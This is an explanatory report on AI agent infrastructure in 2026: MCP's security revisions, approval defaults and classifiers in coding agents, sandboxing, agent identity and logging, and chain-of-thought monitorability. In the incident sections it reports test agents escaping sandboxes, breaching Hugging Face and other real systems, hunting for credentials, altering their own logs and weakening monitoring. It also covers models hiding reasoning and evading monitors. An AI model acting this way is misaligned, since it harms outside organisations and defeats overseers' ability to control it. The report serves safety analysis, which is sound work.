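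MCP defines how two programs, a client and a server, communicate. The client is part of an AI application, such as Claude's desktop app or ChatGPT. The server offers tools or data, such as a company's calendar. The client requests a list of the server's tools and their descriptions, and the application passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server and gives the model the result. As with plugins, a malicious server can attempt prompt injection through a tool's description or result.

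A shared standard saves a lot of work. If 20 AI applications each need to reach 500 services, programmers would have to write 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors, one for each pair. With a common protocol, they write one client for each application and one server for each service, or 520 programs in total. OpenAI's plugin format had brought part of this benefit, because other products could use it too. Microsoft, for example, announced in May 2023 that it would adopt the format for Bing Chat. An MCP server can work in any application that has an MCP client, and those applications now include ChatGPT.

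### From one computer to the internet

Anthropic designed MCP for an application and a server on the same computer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide published by the foundation that now oversees MCP, explains that this made the early design choices reasonable. The application started the server and exchanged text with it through standard input and output, which are channels provided by the operating system. The two programs stayed connected, so each could keep information from earlier messages. A local server also had less need for a login, because only programs on that computer could normally reach it.

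These choices caused trouble when companies began to run MCP servers on the internet. Anyone who finds a remote server's address can send it a request, so a server with private data has to check who is asking. MCP had no authorization rules until the revision of 26 March 2025, four months after its launch. The rules used OAuth, which OpenAI's plugins had supported in 2023, so Anthropic could have included such rules from the start, although they would have done little for the local programs it had in mind. Jaiswal writes that authorization was "often an afterthought" in early MCP deployments.

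The lasting connection also made it harder to spread requests across servers. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and a load balancer divides requests among them. Under the original design, an application and a server began by telling each other their versions and abilities. The server could then open a session and give it a number. After that, either the load balancer had to send all of that application's requests to the copy that held the session, or the copies had to share a store of sessions. A dropped connection could lose the session.

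### The revision of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 MCP's maintainers removed the introductory exchange and the sessions. This made MCP stateless, as OpenAI's Chat Completions interface had been since 2023. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and abilities, so any copy of a server can answer it.

A server can still keep track of a task. Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy books from an online shop. The shop's server could previously keep the basket in the session, where the model couldn't see it. Now the tool that creates the basket returns a basket number, which the model includes when it adds a delivery address or confirms the order. The maintainers prefer this method because the model can also pass the number to other tools.

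The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) and the earlier notice of the trial version by Model Context Protocol (2026) describe several changes that affect safety:

- A client has to check which login server sent a reply before relying on it. This matters because one MCP client often deals with many login servers.
- A client may not use credentials from one login server at another.
- A server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this but didn't require it.
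- New software should no longer use "sampling", which let a server ask the client's model to write text for it. Jaiswal explains that sampling made it harder to work out which side was trusting the other.

The revision also made it easier to ask users for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, already ran its server without sessions and had found it hard to ask users questions during a task. Under the new method, the server replies that it needs an answer, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Supabase plans to use this to ask for approval before a query deletes data.

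The maintainers promised to make future changes more slowly, leaving at least twelve months between deprecating a feature (advising developers to stop using it) and removing it. Sampling will therefore remain in the protocol until at least 28 July 2027. The delay gives developers time to adapt, but a feature can stay available for a year after the maintainers have decided that it complicates security. Companies that make clients can protect their own users sooner by not offering the feature.

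### Testing the change before release

MCP's maintainers had to let other companies try the new version before finishing it. They fixed the text of a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and set aside ten weeks for testing. During that time, maintainers of the official programming libraries had to add support for the new version, and client makers tried it on real work. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries were ready on the release date.

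Five weeks into the trial, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported on an outside review by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic. Akamai found that the revision removed some risks, including those from sessions and from servers asking unprompted questions, but left developers with more to get right. For example, an attacker might alter information that the client now holds and sends back, to gain access to someone else's data.

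Providers had faced the same problem when customers held the conversation. An MCP server can likewise protect the information it sends out from tampering, or check that a basket number belongs to the person who is logged in, but each developer has to implement these protections correctly. Akamai also warned that security software might read one instruction at the top of a message while the server acted on a different one inside it. Under the trial version, servers were already supposed to reject such messages, but this protects only the servers that follow the rule.

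### How much work was it to switch?

In *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, Vaswani (2026) converted one of his early servers. He replaced the old library with the new one and deleted the code that created, stored and cleaned up sessions. The new program was shorter, and any copy of it could answer any request.

Vaswani wrote that the revision was "not a breaking change", while the maintainers had announced that it contained breaking changes. Both descriptions are partly right. The new library can answer both old and new clients, so a simple server can switch to it without cutting any off. A server that relies on sessions is harder to convert, because the library doesn't preserve sessions for old clients. Its operator has to redesign how it stores information, or run the old and new versions side by side until no one uses the old clients. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad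 tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reported that advertising companies faced this kind of rebuilding.

Support for both versions matters because clients and servers update at different times. Suppose that 100 applications use a server, and 20 of them have adopted the new version. A server that accepted only new messages would lose the other 80. Accepting both lets its operator update without losing any applications or waiting for them to update. The library works like the adapter in the example of the 1,001 companies.

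There seems to be no public count of servers that have switched. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one programmer's automated tests may download the same library many times a day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, and said Claude's products would adopt the revision gradually.

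The maintainers changed the protocol while its use was growing quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that by August ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. The foundation presents the revision as a timely response to this growth. Making the change a year later would probably have disrupted many more programs.

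### Why do so many servers still lack a login?

The best available figure on authentication comes from Aleinikov (2026), *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, which reported on 2 December that 53% of 8,774 remote MCP servers, or about 4,650, had no authentication. This was 20 months after the first authorization rules.

Some of these servers may not need a login because they only give out public information, such as weather forecasts or public documents. To judge the danger, one would need to know how many of the 4,650 hold private data or can change something, which the figure doesn't show. It also doesn't show how much each server is used. A few large companies' servers may handle most of the traffic, and those companies have more reason to protect it.

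Even so, the figure shows that a written standard can do little by itself. According to SC Media, the July revision makes the latest version of OAuth mandatory. MCP's maintainers can write this rule, but they can't switch off a server that breaks it. A company that runs a client or a directory has more power, because it can refuse to connect to such servers or list them. Claude's directory had just over 950 servers in July, so most of the servers Aleinikov counted can't have been in it.

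The first version's lack of authorization rules probably explains only part of the problem. It let developers get used to building servers without logins, and some of those servers may still be running. But several revisions of the protocol have since included authorization rules, and developers who set up servers without logins today do so despite them. Adding a login takes work, and the developer who skips it may not be the one whose data leaks.

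### Should the protocol limit which programs an application starts?

MCP's original way of connecting programs on one computer is still in use, and in April 2026 it caused a public dispute. To connect to a local server, an application first has to start it, using a command in the application's settings. OX Security, a cybersecurity company, objected that MCP's official libraries run whatever command they receive. An outsider who can influence that command can run a program on someone else's computer.

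OX estimated that the affected libraries had more than 150 million downloads and that up to 200,000 servers were exposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Both numbers are better read as upper limits, because a download isn't necessarily a running program, and a program that uses the library is at risk only if outsiders can reach the setting. OX directly confirmed the problem on six commercial services with paying customers, and its work led to at least ten official vulnerability reports rated high or critical.

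OX asked Anthropic to change the libraries so that they would start only programs declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected".

A software developer defended Anthropic in the comments below the article. He argued that this type of connection exists to start a program on the user's computer, so it makes no sense to call that a flaw. He added that filtering commands would achieve little, because someone who supplies a malicious server can put the harmful code in the server itself. He thought the companies that run marketplaces for such servers should keep malicious ones out.

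He is right about a user who installs a malicious server. An approved list might allow the command that starts the server, and the server could then do the damage. OX's own research also supports his point about marketplaces, since nine of the 11 MCP directories it tested accepted its test entry.

The argument is weaker when the user hasn't chosen to install anything. OX also found products in which outside input could reach the setting. In those products, a restrictive default in the library could have stopped an unexpected command. Turning it off would have inconvenienced some developers who needed other commands, but the default would have protected the users of products whose developers never thought about the danger.

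Other companies could fix their own products without waiting for Anthropic. When Tom's Hardware published its article, the makers of two affected products, LiteLLM and Bisheng, had already released fixes, while several others had not. Anthropic could still tighten the default in a later version of the libraries, but that version would protect no one until developers installed it. The announcement of the July revision mentions no change to how applications start local servers.

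### Who can change what?

OpenAI controlled both the store and ChatGPT, the main application that used plugins, so it could make most changes there alone. MCP divides the same powers among many companies:

| Change | ChatGPT plugins | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a dangerous tool | OpenAI takes it out of the store | Each directory and each application blocks it separately |
| Require a login | OpenAI rejects plugins without one | The maintainers write a rule, and each server's operator applies it |
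| Ask the user before an action | OpenAI changes ChatGPT | Each application's maker changes its own product |
| Change the message format | OpenAI decides, and plugin developers follow or leave | The maintainers publish a version, and both sides update |
| Shut down the system | OpenAI closes its store | Nobody can |

The store was therefore much better suited to handling an emergency than MCP. If OpenAI learned that a plugin was stealing data, it could cut the plugin off from every ChatGPT user at once. With MCP, Anthropic can block a server in Claude and OpenAI can block it in ChatGPT, but the server will keep working in other applications until their makers block it too.

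But OpenAI's control helped users only when the company chose to use it. OpenAI didn't accept that the problems Iqbal and colleagues reported were a risk to its platform, and the plugin developer who needed its help had no alternative. Anthropic also rejected OX's proposal, but the makers of LiteLLM and Bisheng could still protect their own users.

Openness also gives developers a choice of customers and partners. When OpenAI closed the plugin store, companies that had built ChatGPT plugins lost the main outlet for their work, whereas a company with an MCP server can lose access to one application and still serve the rest. This makes building a server less risky, but it also means that no single company can enforce a safety rule on everyone by threatening to exclude those who break it.

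Both the plugin store and MCP allowed some outside review. In 2023, researchers could download every plugin's manifest, although they couldn't see the code on the developers' servers. MCP also let people comment on a new design before anyone had to adopt it. Changes to MCP start as written proposals, and under a rule introduced with the July revision, a proposal that alters the standard can't become final until the maintainers have an automated test for it. Companies can then use the test to check whether their software follows the changed standard.

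In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Other companies now contribute to the design, including Amazon's cloud division, which contributed the extension for long-running tasks. Anthropic still had considerable influence in April 2026, when it remained responsible for the libraries at the centre of the dispute with OX. A company that disagrees with the maintainers may publish its own version of MCP, but it would have to persuade the makers of both clients and servers to use it.

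## Which permissions and boundaries are being fixed for agents now?

MCP gives an agent a way to request an action, but the settings of the product that runs the agent determine whether the action goes ahead and how much harm it could do. The most important settings are whose login the agent uses, who approves its actions, where it runs, and which internet addresses it can reach. In 2026 companies are writing scripts and forming working habits that depend on the defaults for all four.

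Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent has to read the code, edit files, run tests, perhaps download a software package, and upload the result for colleagues to check. Only the download and the upload need the internet, and perhaps only the upload needs a login. If the agent has the programmer's full access, it could also delete the shop's customer database.

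The main coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, start from different defaults. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

| Setting | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user approves requests to leave the sandbox or go online; automatic review is optional | On most plans for individuals and teams, a classifier allows or blocks actions |
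| Where it runs | In a sandbox on the user's computer, or in a container in OpenAI's cloud | On the user's computer, with an optional sandbox |
| Network | Off until someone turns it on | No fixed limit, but the classifier checks requests |
| Logins | In the cloud version, OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts | The classifier blocks searches for other credentials |

Companies that use agents to operate websites and desktop programs often have to choose the more restrictive settings themselves. OpenAI lets business administrators restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and applications and control its uploads and downloads.

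### Whose login does the agent use?

An agent usually works through its user's own accounts. When ChatGPT queries a company's connected data sources, for example, it uses the connected account's existing permissions, according to OpenAI (2026). An agent that works for a finance director can therefore read any connected data that the director can. The alternative is to give the agent a separate credential that allows only a few actions and soon expires. With such a credential, an online shop's agent could propose changes to the checkout code for an hour but could not publish them.

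Giving an agent a login with limited permissions helps only if the agent can't find one with broader permissions. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Codex's cloud version prevents this by making secrets available only during environment setup.

Companies that give agents full logins would find it hard to switch to narrower access later. Someone would have to work out which permissions each job uses, and a job that needs an unusual permission once a quarter might fail months after the change. The provider can request less access, but the outside service has to offer a narrower credential. Many websites have only one kind of session, so a browser agent gets all of the user's access or none.

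### How carefully do people read approval requests?

Claude Code originally asked its user before every file change and every command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users accepted 93% of these requests in Anthropic's first published figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve a long series of harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

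Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command, which replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

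People and the classifier together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic sells the product that did better. Neither fact easily explains why people got worse as the session went on.

Many users also switch the requests off:

- In *Auto mode is now the default*, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.
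- 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

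*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so this rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

### Replacing the person with a second model

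Both companies now offer a second model that reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under the old default, the agent would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent then found a safer method in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

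Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

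Automatic reviewers approve about as many requests as people do, so they can improve safety only by refusing the right ones, and they still miss some of those. In early tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of the same kind, but it can miss harm done inside the sandbox because it reviews only requests to leave it.

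Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

If a provider brought back approval for every command, unattended work would suffer most. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the results in the morning. Under the old default, an agent could stop at its first approval request and wait until someone arrived.

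### Where does the agent run, and what can it reach?

A sandbox limits what a program can access or change, whatever commands the model issues. On a user's computer, the operating system stops Codex from changing files outside the project folder, so a mistaken command to delete the user's photographs fails. The agent could still damage the project, although Codex protects the record of earlier versions. In OpenAI's cloud, the agent runs in a container that holds none of the user's other files.

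The network setting limits where information can go. An agent that reads a password can't send it to a stranger if it has no connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of the cloud version can keep the internet off, allow only listed addresses or allow everything. They can also block most requests that would send or change data. The agents used by OpenAI's own staff can reach expected addresses but need approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

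Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Tightening a sandbox later would break any job that depends on something outside it, such as a test that downloads data from an unlisted address. On customers' own computers, the change also takes effect only when people update their software. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that companies with a mixture of Codex versions can keep an older restriction in place until every computer has a version that supports the new one.

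OpenAI has already removed one shortcut that customers relied on, the "--full-auto" option, which ran Codex in its sandbox without asking for approval. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that many people used the option in scripts, although the help text didn't list it. OpenAI first added a warning and later deleted the option. The affected scripts were easy to fix, because specifying a sandbox gave much the same behaviour.

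### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models ran in sandboxes without internet access and with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. But the sandboxes could reach an internet-connected internal service that downloaded software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online and leave messages for one another.

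The agents were looking for solutions to test problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. They broke into the model host Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online. The people in charge of the security response in early July did not know how serious this was. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

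OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The day before, it had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It has since isolated its sandboxes more strongly and restricted their internet access. It also requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

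The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude could reach these systems without escaping the test environment because internet access was on, although according to Claude's prompt it was off. The mismatch resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

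The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from the three cases because they were not a controlled comparison.

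Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, store keys outside the sandbox and check the boundary before every test. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. In Anthropic's own tests, a new classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

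Other tests produced similar behaviour. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. Axios reported that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

The companies had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, so these incidents don't show how often customers' agents break into other systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But customers also rely on the kinds of boundaries that failed. A company may believe that its agent's network is closed when someone has left it open, or let the agent reach an address without realising that the service there can forward requests elsewhere.

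### Where do the European Commission's inquiries stand?

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

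Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, developers would have a legal reason to secure their test environments, but this would not directly settle how customers' agents should be set up.

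### Can training make up for a weak boundary?

Whether an agent exploits a gap depends partly on its training. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on, then put it through simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident and the UK institute's tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

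Customers benefit from better training with each new model, without changing any settings. But this experiment can't show how often agents would escape customers' real sandboxes, because another model simulated the results of every tool call.

The software and instructions around a model also affect its behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the July test with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Providers still can't rely on training and prompts alone. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it remains difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

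### How broad should the default be?

A strict default can make agents less safe if it leads people to switch the checks off. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no checks, as in Anthropic's data, and people in the other sessions catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. Approval requests then stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. If a classifier that catches 89% replaces the people, and the same quarter of sessions stays unchecked, about 67% are stopped. A team that reads every request closely could still do better than the classifier, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

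This is a good argument against asking users to approve every action, but a much weaker one for giving agents broad access. Codex completed about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's sample without leaving its sandbox, so a narrow boundary with automatic review of the exceptions preserves most of a coding agent's usefulness. This approach would probably help less with an office agent that works through email and websites, because nearly every useful step takes it outside the sandbox.

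Competition favours products that interrupt users least. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the most active programmers may simply have adopted it first. If only one provider brought back frequent approvals, it could lose these customers. A customer whose agent deletes their files has a reason to want tighter limits, but when an agent breaks into another company, as happened at Hugging Face, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in its settings.

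Providers can still change approval defaults quickly and on their own. Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default for individuals and teams, and began the change a week later. People who had set their own default kept it, and large businesses got more time. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest approval rules that users have written.

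OpenAI has built a stricter control that lets administrators require automatic review for chosen models. When they do, Codex replaces full access with the sandbox, according to a change note listed by Navigara. OpenAI could probably apply the same rule to every customer of its most capable models.

A provider can also tighten sandboxes and network access in its own cloud without waiting for anyone. It can change what a new version does on customers' computers, but users may delay the update or loosen the settings again. Access through logins is the hardest to narrow, because thousands of outside services decide which kinds of access they offer.

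## Which records of agents' identity, actions and reasoning are being fixed now?

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do. When something still goes wrong, an investigator needs records made at the time to find out which agent did it, for whom and why. In 2026 companies and standards bodies are deciding how agents identify themselves and what software logs about their actions. Developers are also making training and design choices that affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

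*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes two incidents that show the need for records of agents' identity and actions. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, which had no standard way to check whether a person had sent it. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, but independent researchers discovered this only shortly before the article appeared in November.

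### How could a website recognise an agent?

Suppose Maria, the choir singer, asks an agent to pay a bill on her bank's website. The agent uses a browser where she is already logged in, so the bank receives much the same requests as when she clicks for herself. Each request includes the browser's name, but any program can copy that text. The bank might notice that the requests come from a provider's data centre, but if the agent runs on Maria's laptop, the bank has less evidence that an agent is involved.

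A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company that operates the agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs parts of each request, such as the destination and the time, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't show that Maria agreed to the payment. For that, the bank can use OAuth. A 2020 extension to OAuth lets one credential name both the account holder and the program acting for her. The bank could then let the agent read her balance but ask Maria to confirm transfers.

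In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Other people could use it to look up the system's safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. An investigator would learn more from this identifier than from an operator's signature, which may cover millions of sessions.

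None of these methods can prove that a visitor is human. An agent that doesn't sign its requests may look like a person, so signatures mainly identify agents whose operators want them identified. To exclude unsigned agents, a bank would have to make its human visitors prove that they are human.

### Payments by agents

Payment companies have a strong reason to identify agents, because someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's consent in signed documents called mandates. Maria could sign a mandate that lets her agent buy two concert tickets for up to €100 when they go on sale. If the agent spends €300, the mandate shows that it exceeded her instructions. The mandate would be much less useful in a dispute if she had asked for "good seats, not too expensive".

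OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. The agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, which limits the loss if the agent makes a mistake.

Some of the technical parts are finished standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are newer and less settled:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| OAuth, for giving a program limited access to an account | Finished standard, widely used |
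| Signatures on web requests | Finished standard since 2024 |
| Rules for agents' use of these signatures | Drafts from a group that the Internet Engineering Task Force formed in 2025 |
| Guidance from the US standards institute NIST on agent identity | In preparation since February 2026; voluntary |
| The two payment protocols | Published by companies, which can still revise them |

Operators can add signatures later without changing their models, and websites can require signatures once enough agents use them. Neither step would label past visits, though an investigator could try to match the times and network addresses in a bank's log with those in an operator's log, but only if both companies had kept their logs.

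### What does a useful log contain?

When the online shop's support assistant issues a refund, a useful log entry records the time, the model's version, the customer, the tool call and its result. It also records who or what approved the refund and which documents the assistant had read.

In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, a single message could contain both text and a tool call, and Coffey and Mital point out that customers couldn't tell which came first. The Responses API returns an ordered list instead, which they recommend for auditing.

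No single company has the whole record of what an agent did. The model provider sees that the model asked for a €40 refund, the shop knows whether its software allowed it, and the bank knows whether the money moved. To join these logs, the companies need a common reference. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) fixed the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a number that stays with a request as it passes from one program to the next. According to MCP, a trace can start in the user's application, follow a tool call through the server, and continue into other systems that the server calls.

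MCP no longer has sessions, so a server needs a trace identifier, or something like a basket number, to group the requests from one conversation.

Engineers designed trace identifiers for finding faults, so they work well when everyone cooperates. They carry no signature, so a malicious program can change or drop one. To save money, companies often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow server but may not include the one request an investigator needs.

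An agent may interfere with its own log. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken monitoring of internal work. A log is therefore better evidence if it is kept on a separate system, where the agent can't change or delete entries.

### What changes when an agent has a memory?

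Some agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose that on Monday a company's purchasing agent reads an email with a supplier's new bank details and saves them. On Friday the agent pays €5,000 into that account. Friday's log shows a payment that matches the saved details, so nothing looks wrong. If the email was fraudulent, an investigator can discover this only by tracing the note back to Monday's message. So the log has to record where each note came from and keep the old version when the agent rewrites it.

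Agents that work for a long time also summarise their own history to save space. An agent might write in its summary that the user approved a payment when she had approved only a draft. It would then act on the summary, and nobody could correct the mistake without the original conversation. The company can keep the original in its log even though the model no longer reads it.

Whoever runs the agent's software can start logging at any time. It may be possible to reconstruct some past actions from other companies' records, such as a bank's record of a payment. That record won't show what the agent had read beforehand, and nobody can recover the missing parts of a conversation from its summary.

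### Why is written reasoning evidence?

An action log shows what an agent did but often not why. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning and warn the operator or block the action.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations made the first joint statement on the value of models' written reasoning as a record. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), gave two reasons why this reasoning can reveal a model's intentions.

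One reason is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it can return results from later layers to earlier ones only by writing a token and reading it again. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most about 100 steps in sequence before it writes anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 100,000. A model therefore needs to write down its reasoning for a sufficiently hard task, and it usually writes in language people can follow because it learned from human text.

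The other reason is that models often explain themselves out of habit, even when they could do a task without writing. Researchers have found models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues considered habit a weaker protection, because a model could lose it or learn to override it. They also warned that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that harmless-looking text doesn't prove that a model is safe.

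### How could the reasoning become less useful?

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct results. If they also reward reasoning that looks polite or harmless, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the reasoning and still act on them. Even without such rewards, long training can make a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the text.

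A new design could also let models reason more without writing. A looped Transformer passes each token through the same layers several times. With four passes, the 100-layer model could perform about 400 steps before writing a token. In other experimental designs, the model reasons mostly in numbers that it never turns into words.

Readable reasoning can still be misleading. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, identify three such problems and the tests for each:

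| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and invents a justification | Add a hint that influences the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write, but the words don't describe its computation | Alter the reasoning and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning and check whether performance drops |

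Developers can accidentally damage the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning during training, but found that it had done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

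### What did researchers measure in 2026?

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published its own tests of several companies' models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

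凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a test that barred models from writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and roughly estimated the limit at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade.

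UK AISI also told models to leave certain information out of their reasoning. Korbak (2025) had said in a talk the year before, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models often failed to do this. The newer models did better, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, but not how often they hide information in ordinary use.

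In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model's usual safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

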